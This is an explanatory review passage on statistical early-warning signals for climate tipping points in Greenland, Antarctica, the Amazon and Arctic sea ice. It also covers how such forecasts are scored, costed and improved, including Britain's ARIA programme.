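Boers and Rypdal (2021), in *Critical slowing down suggests that the western Greenland Ice Sheet is close…*, combined melt records with temperatures from weather stations and computer simulations to reconstruct the height of the ice surface since 1880. They preferred height because it describes the condition of the ice sheet, whereas each year's melt depends heavily on that summer's weather. Blaustein reports in *Warning Signs of Tipping Point for Greenland Ice Sheet* that the variance of the heights grew sharply and their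 autocorrelation approached 1. Boers and Rypdal concluded that this part of the ice sheet is close to a critical transition, mainly because of the melt-elevation feedback.

The news article *Part of the Greenland ice sheet may be close to a tipping point* (2021) went further, saying that this part of the ice sheet "has reached a tipping point". Rising indicators cannot establish that, because they show movement toward a threshold, not that it has been crossed. They also do not give a critical temperature. The range of 0.8 to 3.2 °C in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Parts of Greenland may be on the verge of tipping* (2021) comes from earlier simulations of the whole ice sheet.

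The signal comes from the basin of Jakobshavn, Greenland's fastest-retreating glacier. The glaciologist Alexander Robinson told Blaustein that this region is the "weak underbelly" of the ice sheet, where change might appear first. He added that the results may not apply elsewhere. Boers said the signal might seem regional only because other areas lack long, accurate records. But *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* points out that ice loss is accelerating differently in different basins.

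Boers and Rypdal focused on one feedback, but others could also affect the ice sheet's stability. Bare ice absorbs more sunlight than snow, which could destabilise the sheet further, while warmer air brings more snowfall, which could halt the loss at an intermediate height. Lohmann adds that the bedrock rises slowly as the weight of the ice decreases, which could make the ice sheet lose stability at a Hopf bifurcation instead of a fold. In that case, a forecast that extrapolated the recovery rate to a fold would give the wrong date.

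*Do Inner Greenland's Melt Rate Dynamics Approach Coastal Ones?* (Heßler and Kamps, 2024) re-analysed two melt records used by Boers and Rypdal, one from inland and one from the coastal Nuussuaq peninsula. Both had shown rising autocorrelation and variance. The usual conversion of autocorrelation into a recovery rate requires positive autocorrelation and assumes that correlations fade exponentially. The melt rates do not fit that assumption because they swing up and down over several decades.

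Heßler and Kamps therefore fitted a more flexible equation in moving windows:

dx/dt = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³ + random forcing

The recovery rate is the negative of the cubic's slope at the resting state. By this measure, the inland ice began to lose stability around 1914 and approached the lower stability of the coast around 1975. This supports Boers and Rypdal. But the fast fluctuations also grew in both records, possibly because the atmosphere above the ice became more variable. Some of the rise in variance may therefore come from the weather rather than the ice.

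The harder problem is that the ice sheet as a whole takes centuries or longer to adjust, while the height record covers only about 140 years. By Held and Kleinen's formula, if the recovery time is 1,000 years, the error in a recovery rate estimated from 140 years of data is nearly four times the rate, too large to reveal a change. Lenton told Blaustein that finding the signal in such a sluggish system was "a real pleasant surprise". If the slowing is real, it probably occurs in a process faster than the adjustment of the whole ice sheet, such as the response of the surface to warm summers. The longer melt record helps only a little, because *Predicting Instabilities in Transient Landforms and Interconnected Ecosystems* analyses it in 100-year windows, and only three of these fit into the time since 1675 without overlapping.

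### Antarctic glaciers

Satellite records are too short to show slowing in the parts of the ice that respond most slowly, so researchers have looked for evidence in the distant past. *Decadal-scale onset and termination of Antarctic ice-mass loss during the last deglaciation* uses debris that melting icebergs dropped on the floor of the Scotia Sea. Layers rich in debris mark episodes at the end of the last ice age when Antarctica abruptly began to lose ice faster. Autocorrelation and variance rose before some of these episodes, but not most. The sediment record may be too coarse to preserve the signal, so this result does not rule out thresholds.

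Ice-sheet models give a more specific warning sign. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts* (2025) cites simulations in which mass loss at present rates precedes the collapse of particular West Antarctic glaciers. Glaciologists can measure that loss now, without a long series of fluctuations. They do not know how many years separate the warning from the threshold, which a planner would need to know to decide when to build sea defences. The review proposes testing two other precursors in models: meltwater that cracks open the floating ice shelves, and the temperature of the seawater beneath them.

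Lohmann expects that Antarctica would lose its ice in steps, as different regions crossed different thresholds, so even a reliable warning for one glacier would not apply to the whole ice sheet.

### The Amazon rainforest

In 2022 Chris Boulton, Tim Lenton and Niklas Boers reported that more than three quarters of the Amazon rainforest had been losing resilience since the early 2000s. Their main data were satellite measurements from 1991 to 2016 of how strongly vegetation weakens the microwaves rising from the ground, which depends on the water in its leaves and wood. After removing the trend and the seasonal cycle, they found that the lag-1 autocorrelation had risen, most strongly in drier areas and near human activity.

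The proposed mechanism is the forest's recycling of its own rain. The study did not estimate how much warming or clearing the forest could survive. It contributed by examining more than the average state of the vegetation, which can stay nearly the same while recovery slows.

The main objection concerns the satellite data. No single instrument covers the whole period, so the makers of the dataset merge several and adjust them to agree on averages and trends. Smith, Zotta and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series*, point out that this adjustment does not guarantee consistent variance or autocorrelation. Boulton, Lenton and Boers are co-authors, so they helped develop this criticism of their own method.

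A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose the true signal has variance v and monthly autocorrelation φ, and each measurement has a random error of variance n. The errors in successive months are unrelated, so they add to the variance but not to the correlation between months. The measured autocorrelation is

φ v/(v + n)

With φ = 0.6 and an error as large as the signal (n = v), the measured autocorrelation is 0.30. If the makers later replace the single sensor with four equally good ones and average their readings, n falls to v/4 and the measured autocorrelation rises to 0.48. An analyst would conclude that recovery had slowed by almost 40 per cent, although the forest had not changed.

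The measured variance would fall by more than a third at the same time, whereas real slowing would raise it. Better sensors should also show up as a step when the new instruments begin, not as a steady trend. These checks can expose the error at a single location. Smith and colleagues find that the bias is usually worse when researchers average the indicators over a large region, and that individual series remain fairly reliable if the sensors are good enough. Maps of local trends are therefore better evidence than a single curve for the whole Amazon.

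Clouds, smoke and missing months can also distort the indicators. *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (Liu, Morr and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem. If a five-year window of monthly data contains one false value, six standard deviations from the average, the variance rises by about 60 per cent and an autocorrelation of 0.6 falls to 0.38. When the window moves past the false value, the autocorrelation returns to 0.6, and the forest appears to lose resilience.

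Other studies use vegetation greenness, which satellites measure from reflected light. Greenness is a poor indicator in a dense forest, because once leaves cover the ground, more leaves hardly change the reflection. Smith and Boers (2023), in *Reliability of vegetation resilience estimates depends on biomass density*, judge optical data broadly unreliable for estimating resilience in dense tropical forests, but have more confidence in the data where vegetation is sparser. Microwaves penetrate further into the canopy, so this problem affects the 2022 result less.

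The satellites also measure a property that recovers much faster than the forest could regrow. A monthly autocorrelation of 0.6 corresponds to a recovery time of two months, and a five-year window is long enough to estimate such a rate to within about 26 per cent. A canopy might regain water and leaves within two months of a dry spell, but replacing trees takes decades. Slower canopy recovery may well mean that the forest is closer to its limit, but that is an additional assumption, and the satellite record is too short to test it.

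Lohmann also questions whether the forest has a single limit. It might respond to drier conditions by thinning out in patterns, or some regions might turn to savanna while others survive. Widespread slowing could precede either outcome.

### The South American monsoon

Moist air from the Atlantic blows west across the Amazon, dropping rain that the trees return to the air as vapour. When vapour condenses into rain, it releases heat, and the warmed air rises and draws in more moist air from the ocean. Clearing the forest reduces the moisture in the air, so less heat is released and the inflow weakens.

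Nils Bochow and Niklas Boers built this feedback into a model of moisture moving across the Amazon, and the model showed a critical transition as the forest shrank. They found changes in observations and reanalysis data similar to those that preceded the transition in the model. In 2023 they concluded that the coupled system of forest and monsoon was approaching a transition to much drier conditions because of forest loss from clearing, drought and fire.

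Using the model to choose what to look for is sounder than searching the data first, because it leaves less room to select a favourable region afterwards. But the claim still depends on the model, because the same simple model supplies both the threshold and the list of signals, and a false assumption in it would affect both. Lohmann objects that the variability of rainfall rises in some places and falls in others nearby, as does the variability of ocean temperature and salinity around the AMOC, and calls the evidence highly uncertain.

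The monsoon result should not count as independent confirmation of the Amazon result, because both concern the same forest and the same recycling of rain, and clearing trees changes the rainfall and vegetation signals together.

### Arctic summer sea ice

The 2008 review ranked the loss of Arctic summer sea ice among the greatest threats. In its announcement, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research put the threshold at 0.5 to 2 °C of global warming and said the world might already have passed it. The institute warned that the summer ice could disappear within a few decades because of the ice-albedo feedback.

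Two kinds of simple model supported the claim. One, like Budyko's, divides the planet into bands of latitude but ignores the seasons. The other includes the seasons but treats the Arctic as a single column of ice and water. Both can have two stable states under the same conditions. Detailed climate models include the same feedback, yet their summer ice usually shrinks smoothly, roughly in proportion to global temperature. In *The reversibility of sea ice loss in a state-of-the-art climate model*, Armour, Eisenman and colleagues (2011) raised carbon dioxide in one such model until the ice was gone, then lowered it, and found no sign of a second stable state.

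Wagner and Eisenman (2015), in *How Climate Model Complexity Influences Sea Ice Stability*, explained the disagreement with a model that contains both seasons and latitudes:

∂E/∂t = aS − (A + BT) + D∇²T + F_b + F

E is the heat stored in the ocean's upper layer or, when negative, the heat needed to melt the ice. The terms on the right are absorbed sunlight, heat radiated to space, heat that winds and currents bring from neighbouring latitudes, heat from the deep ocean, and the climate forcing.

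The model has a threshold when the seasons and the heat transport are left out. At the pole, yearly average sunlight is 180 watts per square metre. Ice absorbs 40 per cent of it and open water 60 per cent, a difference of 36 watts. Each degree of warming sends another 2.1 watts to space (the value of B), so open water can stay about 17 °C warmer than ice under the same forcing. Both states are stable over a range of forcing 36 watts wide.

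Heat transport narrows this range because an ice-free patch loses much of its extra heat to its colder surroundings. The seasons also narrow it. The pole is dark in winter, so reflectivity matters only for part of the year. The ice edge also moves across many latitudes between March and September, which makes the abrupt difference between ice and water gradual in the yearly average. With realistic values for both effects, the ice retreats smoothly and returns along the same path. Wagner and Eisenman had to reduce both effects by at least a factor of three to produce an instability.

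Statistical signals had meanwhile been confusing. *A recent tipping point in the Arctic sea-ice cover* (2012) proposed that the ice had passed a bifurcation in 2007, when its seasonal cycle suddenly became larger. The satellite data contained no consistent warning beforehand. One indicator rose, but overall the ice had appeared more stable in the preceding decade, when an approaching bifurcation should have made it less stable.

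Bathiany, van der Bolt and colleagues (2016) offer an explanation for changes in the ice's recovery rate that doesn't require a tipping point, in *Trends in sea-ice variability on the way to an ice-free Arctic*. Thin ice lets heat escape from the water below more easily than thick ice, so it grows back faster. As the Arctic warms, the ice recovers from disturbances more quickly until the summer ice has gone. Recovery then slows because the Arctic increasingly behaves like open ocean, which takes longer to warm and cool.

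This pattern of faster and then slower recovery appeared in two simple models and in a comprehensive climate model. Switching off the ice-albedo feedback in the simple models removed the abrupt loss of winter ice but not the pattern. The feedback only added peaks in the recovery time, around the loss of winter ice in both models and also around the loss of summer ice in one. The broad pattern was therefore the same whether or not a threshold lay ahead. The real climate is also changing too fast for yearly data to reveal reliable changes in autocorrelation.

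Wagner and Eisenman's model planet shows how such trends could mislead. The autocorrelation of its September ice area rose while the variance fell. An observer who looked only at autocorrelation, and whose record ended 60 years into the 300-year warming, would have wrongly predicted a sudden loss of the remaining ice. Someone measuring ice volume instead would not have made this prediction, because both its autocorrelation and its variance fell.

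The evidence on winter ice is less settled. Hankel and Tziperman (2023) find that a threshold reappears in a model where air above open water can overturn, forming clouds and trapping heat through the polar night. They also find that results from comprehensive climate models are inconclusive. The reversibility of summer ice loss therefore does not show that year-round ice loss would be as easy to reverse.

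### How the cases compare

Proverbio and colleagues identify three separate requirements for a useful warning. The system must be able to tip in a way that produces the signals, the available data must be good enough to reveal them, and the signals must distinguish systems that will tip from those that will not. The table compares the four cases on the first two requirements.

| Case | Record | Recovery time | Do variance and autocorrelation agree? | Physical evidence for a threshold |
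|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Greenland | Heights since 1880, melt since 1675 | Centuries or more for the whole sheet | Yes, both rise | Several ice-sheet models, mostly of the whole sheet |
| Amazon | Satellites, 1991–2016 | Months for the canopy, decades for trees | Sensor changes can drive them apart | Rain recycling, but the threshold is uncertain |
| South American monsoon | Rainfall and other observations | Short for the air, decades for the forest | Rainfall variability rises and falls in neighbouring areas | A simple model, which also supplied the signals |
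| Arctic summer sea ice | Satellites since 1979 | About 1 year with ice, 5 without | No, for ice area in a model | Simple models only; fuller models show none |

Arctic sea ice has the longest record relative to its recovery time. By the formula used for Greenland, 47 years of data give an error of about 21 per cent if the ice recovers in one year, and 46 per cent if it takes five. Better data would not have made the forecast correct, because the threshold in the simple models resulted from processes they left out. Researchers settled the question by studying heat transport and the seasons.

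The claim for Greenland has better support than the others, because both indicators rise and ice-sheet models developed independently of the statistical work support a threshold. Its record, though, is the shortest relative to the time the system takes to recover. The signal is a reason to take the danger in that region seriously, but it doesn't measure how far the whole ice sheet is from its threshold.

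The Amazon evidence is harder to interpret. There are enough data to detect slower recovery in the canopy, and the feedback is real, but the satellite sensors have changed and nobody has shown that slower canopy recovery means the forest is less likely to survive. One way to test this would be to compare tree loss in later droughts between places where satellites showed slower recovery and places where they did not.

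## How can the skill of these forecasts be measured and improved?

Slower recovery in Greenland or the Amazon can't be scored as a right or wrong forecast until a researcher states what will happen and by when. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to turn such trends into forecasts and tested it on simulated systems. Du Plessis and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, extend the method to forecasts that someone might act on.

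### From a trend to a forecast

The forecaster first defines the event, usually as the moment when a measured quantity starts to change faster than a set limit. For the AMOC, the quantity might be a sea surface temperature. The forecaster then chooses a time horizon H and forecasts whether the event will begin within it.

The forecast relies on the straight-line fall of α², the square of the recovery rate, as steadily rising forcing approaches a fold. The forecaster estimates α in a moving window, fits a line to the recent values of α², and extends it to the end of the horizon:

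score = α² now + (change in α² per unit of time) × H

An alarm goes off if the score is below a chosen level k. If k is zero, the alarm goes off when the line reaches zero within the horizon.

If the freshwater forcing in Stommel's ocean model rises from 0.08 to 0.16 over 80 time units, α² falls from 0.68 to 0.36, or by 0.004 per unit. At that rate, α² would reach zero after another 90 units. The score is the value of α² extrapolated to the end of the forecast horizon. It is 0.16 for a horizon of 50 units, which gives no alarm, and −0.04 for a horizon of 100 units, which triggers one.

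Estimates of α from real data contain errors. If the earlier estimate is 20 per cent too high and the later one 20 per cent too low, the line reaches zero after 25 units instead of 90. If the errors are reversed, α² seems to rise and the line never reaches zero. Raising k above zero makes missed events less likely but false alarms more likely.

Ashwin and colleagues tested the method on a one-variable system with a fold. In half of their simulations the forcing rose past the threshold, and in the other half it stopped short. The forecasts were good when the threshold was close and the horizon short, but their skill dropped quickly for longer horizons or earlier forecasts.

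They also found conditions in which extrapolation fails although the threshold is an ordinary fold:

- The forcing may turn back. In one run it came close to the threshold and then retreated, and the method predicted a tipping event that never came.
- Another part of the system may recover more slowly than the critical mode until just before the threshold, so the measured recovery rate shows no trend until then.
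- A small tipping event may come before a large one. The trend before the small event contains no information about the large one.

The forcing on a system can also come from another system that tips. For example, meltwater from a slow ice sheet could push a faster ocean current towards its threshold. If the current tips while the ice sheet is still collapsing, extrapolation works for the current only once the collapse has begun, even with decades of earlier measurements.

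### Scoring the alarms

Two rates describe how well an alarm works. The true-positive rate is the share of tipping cases in which the alarm went off, and the false-positive rate is the share of stable cases in which it went off. Raising k increases both. Plotting one against the other for every k gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is the score Proverbio and colleagues used for the beehives. Informedness is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate at a single value of k, so it is 1 for perfect alarms and 0 for guessing.

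An invented example shows what these scores leave out. Suppose researchers could watch 10,000 ocean circulations, 200 of which will tip within the next 50 years, using a detector with three settings.

| Setting | Alarms among the 200 that tip | Alarms among the 9,800 that do not | Share of alarms that are false | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 120 | 98 | 45% | 0.59 |
| Middle | 180 | 980 | 84% | 0.80 |
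| Loose | 198 | 3,920 | 95% | 0.59 |

The middle setting detects nine of every ten tipping events and gives a false alarm in one of every ten stable cases. Even so, 84 per cent of its alarms are false, because there are 49 stable circulations for every one that tips. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only 20 of the 8,840 circulations without one go on to tip.

Simple accuracy is a worse guide, because a detector that never raises an alarm is right 98 per cent of the time here, while the middle setting is right only 90 per cent of the time. Du Plessis and colleagues prefer informedness because it doesn't depend on how common tipping is. For the same reason, it cannot show what share of alarms are false, and neither can the AUC, which is about 0.95 in this example. A forecaster also needs an estimate of how often tipping happens. Studies that include only past tipping events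 cannot provide one, which is how the prosecutor's fallacy arises.

A forecaster who gives probabilities instead of alarms can use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In the example:

- Forecasting 2 per cent for every circulation scores 0.0196.
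- Forecasting 16 per cent after an alarm at the middle setting, and 0.2 per cent otherwise, scores 0.0172.
- Treating every alarm as certain, and every silence as safe, scores 0.10.

The detector therefore improves the forecast by about 12 per cent if the forecaster interprets its alarms correctly, but makes the forecast five times worse if the forecaster assumes every alarm is correct.

Nobody can calculate such scores for the real climate, which has only one history. Researchers have to test the methods on simulations, some of which tip and some of which do not, and the scores apply to the Earth only as far as the simulations resemble it. Du Plessis and colleagues add that there is no accepted way to calculate the probability that a method's assumptions hold. They therefore want forecasters to state that any forecast depends on those assumptions, and to repeat the analysis with every defensible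 version of the data.

### What a false alarm costs

Du Plessis and colleagues point out that if an action costs nothing and would help in a tipping event, people should take it without waiting for a warning. A warning is useful when acting is expensive, and the right setting for the alarm then depends on the costs.

Suppose acting on an alarm costs 1 unit and fully prevents the loss from tipping. The table gives the total cost for the 10,000 circulations, which is the cost of acting plus the losses from missed events.

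| Loss from one tipping event | Strict | Middle | Loose | Never act | Always act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,018 | 1,360 | 4,138 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 4,218 | 2,160 | 4,218 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 40,218 | 11,160 | 5,118 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The strict setting is cheapest when the loss is small and the loose one when it is large, even though 95 per cent of the loose setting's alarms are false. Choosing the setting with the highest informedness would always give the middle one. This method is sure to find the cheapest setting only when the loss, multiplied by the probability of tipping, equals the cost of acting, as in the second row. Ashwin and colleagues choose the k that comes closest to perfect detection, which also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a government should not adopt the same k without considering its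 own costs.

Different users would therefore need different alarms. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest a "dashboard" with settings for each user. They also count lost credibility as a harm, since people may ignore a system that has often been wrong.

Delays reduce the value of a warning further. If a warning comes 20 years before the threshold, and governments take 10 years to agree on emission cuts that need another 15 to take effect, the cuts take effect five years after the threshold is crossed. They can still prevent tipping if the system can withstand an overshoot of that length. Adaptation, such as building sea defences, does not have to be finished before the threshold is crossed, but its costs come before its benefits, and a false alarm brings only the costs.

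Successful action also makes these forecasts harder to score, because if emission cuts prevent a tipping event that would otherwise have happened, a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

### Lohmann's catch-22

Better scoring does not solve the problem that Lohmann calls a "catch-22". Even if a researcher can show that slower recovery caused a rise in variance and autocorrelation in an ocean record, the researcher still cannot tell from that signal whether a minor rearrangement or a collapse lies ahead. That requires a realistic model of the system's alternative states, which the generic signal was meant to make unnecessary.

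A researcher who cannot show that slower recovery caused the signal has two options. Trying other records makes a chance result more likely, and looking for the same signal in a climate model makes the researcher depend on the model again.

Starting from a model leads to a similar problem. Even if slower recovery clearly precedes a simulated collapse, a different quantity may recover more slowly in the real ocean, because models represent processes such as the sinking of water imperfectly. A researcher who cannot identify the cause of the signal can still check whether it appears in many models. But this check makes no use of the theory of critical slowing down, and another statistic that the models share might give a better warning.

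Lohmann calls this view "purposely pessimistic" and accepts early-warning signals as one of several lines of evidence. Lohmann recommends using realistic models to find a quantity that should slow down, checking that it fits the physics of the feedback, and only then looking for the signal in observations. The models should also show one clear, large tipping point instead of a series of small ones.

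Du Plessis and colleagues largely accept that a warning needs a model. Their proposed warning system combines climate models with observations from the start, and they agree that a trend in stability cannot show how long a collapse would take or what would follow. They defend the forecasts by arguing that a user can weigh a probability of tipping within 20 to 50 years against the cost of acting, even if much about the event is uncertain.

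Under both positions, a warning requires a model, so the remaining question is how good the model has to be. Models that differ on where a threshold lies may still share the same mechanism. If so, they could be used to identify what to measure, and observations could then show how close the threshold is. Lohmann proposes comparing models for this purpose. However, models of the AMOC do not yet agree on whether greenhouse warming causes a collapse.

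In June 2026, 61 experts from 11 countries met to discuss the AMOC and broadly agreed that statistical early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in real-world use, according to *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026). They were concerned about false alarms and thought that too little can be learned from the signals without a deeper physical understanding of the system.

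### Training a program on simulated tipping

One way to improve the forecasts is to train a program to detect an approaching threshold. In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a deep-learning classifier on simulated records of systems approaching bifurcations, adjusting the program's many parameters until it sorted the records correctly. All systems near a given type of bifurcation obey similar equations, so a program trained on simulations might also detect the approach in real data.

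A trained classifier can use features of the fluctuations that variance and autocorrelation miss. Du Plessis and colleagues report that classifiers distinguish tipping from stable cases with more hits and fewer false alarms than the standard indicators, and can give warning earlier. Later researchers have trained classifiers for rate-induced and noise-induced tipping.

The classifiers perform much worse on records unlike those in their training set, and tend to give false alarms on them. A real ocean record might differ from the training set in its noise, its gaps or the speed of its forcing. Researchers usually subtract the trend from a record before classifying it, but some argue that when the system is far from equilibrium, a classifier does better with the trend left in.

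The probabilities are also hard to interpret. Some classifiers give a probability of 1 long before the event, although future forcing could still change the outcome. The output depends on the share of training records that tip. If half of them do, an output of 0.9 means a 90 per cent probability in a population where half the cases tip. In a population where only 2 per cent tip, the same evidence implies a probability of about 16 per cent.

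One group tried to improve forecasts with in-context learning, in which a program adapts to examples supplied with a question. Their program had learned only from bifurcations, but it recognised rate- and noise-induced tipping with reasonable skill. Other researchers train programs to estimate the distance to the threshold, or the time left, instead of giving a yes or no answer. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that any working warning system needs a representative set of records without tipping, because false alarms could be expensive.

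### Measuring in the direction of the edge state

Another approach is to measure a better quantity. Lohmann, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points*, use the edge state, the unstable state on the boundary between two outcomes. For the chair, this is the position balanced on the back legs. Large fluctuations tend to carry a system towards its edge state. As the threshold nears, the edge state moves closer and fluctuations towards it grow most.

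They demonstrated this with the version of Stommel's ocean model that has separate temperature and salinity differences, T and S, between the boxes. The flow is q = T − S. As the model approached its threshold, the variance of the flow doubled, but the variance of T + S rose much further and more steadily. The variance of 2T − S hardly rose.

The flow is weaker in the edge state than in the normal one and mixes the boxes less, so both T and S are larger. The two increases largely cancel in T − S but add up in T + S. The strength of the circulation is therefore a poor quantity to monitor in this model, even though it is what people want to know about.

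In a model that divides the world ocean into five boxes, the variance of salinity in the northern and the tropical Atlantic grew about tenfold before the collapse. The variance of a weighted difference between the two, which points towards the edge state, grew almost twentyfold. Salinity in the Southern Ocean and the Indo-Pacific did not fluctuate more than before.

Lohmann and colleagues compared 83 quantities in a three-dimensional model of the global ocean. The deep Atlantic was colder and fresher in the edge state than in either the strong or the collapsed circulation, so deep temperature and salinity are good candidates for monitoring. But researchers have few long records from the deep Atlantic.

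### Operator methods

A third group of methods, based on work by the mathematician Bernard Koopman, is used to look for the slow mode in the data. Even when a system is nonlinear, the expected values of functions of its state follow linear equations, provided that the set of functions is large enough. Researchers can use these equations to calculate modes, each with its own decay rate, and identify the slowest.

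The pair of equations in which κ raised the variance of x without changing any recovery rate shows the benefit. In that pair, dx/dt = −x + κy and dy/dt = −2y, plus noise. The combination z = x + κy obeys

dz/dt = −z + noise

so it recovers at a rate of 1 whatever the value of κ. Its lag-1 autocorrelation therefore stays at 0.37, while that of x rises with κ. Monitoring the slowest mode instead of x therefore removes the false alarm, as Chekroun and Lucarini demonstrate for a similar system.

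Nathaniel and colleagues describe a system with a few modes and measure the error when this description is used to predict the next step. The error should grow near a bifurcation, because more slow modes matter there and the fluctuations are larger. For rate-induced tipping, they add the forcing to the description, and the error grows when the system fails to keep up with its moving stable state.

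In simple models and a box model of the AMOC, this error generally separated tipping from stable runs better than the standard indicators. The advantage was clearest for rate-induced tipping, where variance and autocorrelation often rose in runs that stayed stable. The error also rose before real transitions, including a 1996 electricity blackout in North America and the formation of ice caps 34 million years ago. These records provide little evidence about false alarms, because the researchers chose ones that contain a transition.

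The hardest test used the ten NASA simulations mentioned earlier. With the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait as the forcing, the error rose earlier and more strongly in the two runs in which the AMOC weakened sharply, with a marked increase around 2150. Autocorrelation did not rise consistently. An indicator with no skill would have a 1 in 45 chance of ranking the two weakening runs above the other eight. The result is suggestive, but researchers can choose among many forcings and sets of functions, and some choices worked much better than others.

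Nathaniel and colleagues also found that the slowest mode took longer to fade in the runs that did not tip, the opposite of what critical slowing down would suggest. They link this to a gradual return to the stronger circulation. They also warn that for rate-induced tipping, a rising error is hard to interpret without stable runs for comparison, which do not exist for the real ocean.

### Many places instead of many years

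Short records are a problem for all these methods, so some researchers measure many places at one moment and calculate how much they differ, instead of tracking variation over time. Lohmann notes that this can improve a warning if the places affect one another only weakly, because the researcher doesn't need a moving window or a way to subtract the trend.

The method is less simple when the places differ to begin with. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, shows that the expected variance across places is the sum of two parts:

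expected spatial variance = variance of the resting states + variance from fluctuations

Only the variance from fluctuations grows without limit near a threshold. Suppose differences between the resting states of a forest's patches contribute 9 units of variance and fluctuations around those states contribute 1. If the recovery rate halves, the fluctuations contribute 2 units and the total rises by only 10 per cent, from 10 to 11. A researcher who knows each patch's resting state can subtract it and see the remaining variance double. A shift in the resting states could also hide the rise in variance or produce a similar one.

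The method fails if all the places fluctuate together, because they then do not differ from one another. Other spatial statistics are less reliable than variance. In simulations on five networks, from a square grid to the US power grid, the same statistic could rise or fall before tipping, depending on which control parameter changed. In Masuda's theory, spatial skewness and kurtosis (measures of lopsidedness and of extreme values) approach limits that depend on the network, so neither changes in the same direction before tipping on every network.

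Subtracting a baseline for the Amazon would require satellite data from a time when every patch was far from its threshold, but the data begin in 1991, when clearing was already under way.

### Building a warning system

In February 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, began funding the largest effort to turn this research into working forecasts, a programme on the Greenland ice sheet and the subpolar gyre. Britain's National Oceanography Centre (NOC, 2025) put the budget at £81 million over five years. ARIA's *Forecasting Tipping Points* now gives a figure of £114 million and lists 25 teams. One of the programme's projects, AdvanTip, produced the work of Du Plessis and colleagues. According to the University of Exeter, AdvanTip chose the gyre because it could tip quickly and soon, so critical slowing down may be detectable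 beforehand.

ARIA's *From signals to decisions* (2026) describes the programme after 18 months. Teams are assembling new records of the North Atlantic, developing autonomous instruments for extreme conditions, improving models of the ice and ocean, and devising ways to separate warnings from natural variability. The programme has not yet produced a forecast of a tipping event.

The next phase is meant to connect six parts: ocean measurements, measurements of Greenland's meltwater, a continuously updated estimate of the ocean's state, detection of warning signals, forecasts one to ten years ahead, and advice on impacts and responses. ARIA plans to test a first complete version on a real user's decision in late 2027. New teams had until 2 December 2026 to apply.

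Talks with people in government, finance and fisheries led ARIA to focus the programme on which decisions depend on better information and when it will be too late to make them, instead of on the date of tipping. ARIA does not claim that anyone can predict an exact date. In an article for WWF, it wrote that a warning system for climate tipping points "may not even be possible".

Researchers can check the plan's one- to ten-year forecasts against observations sooner than any other part of it. If a team predicts the gyre's temperature and salinity for 2030, measurements will show how large the error was, and repeated forecasts would build a record of skill. That record would test the models and measurements behind a tipping forecast, but it would test the tipping forecast itself only if the gyre tipped during the trial.
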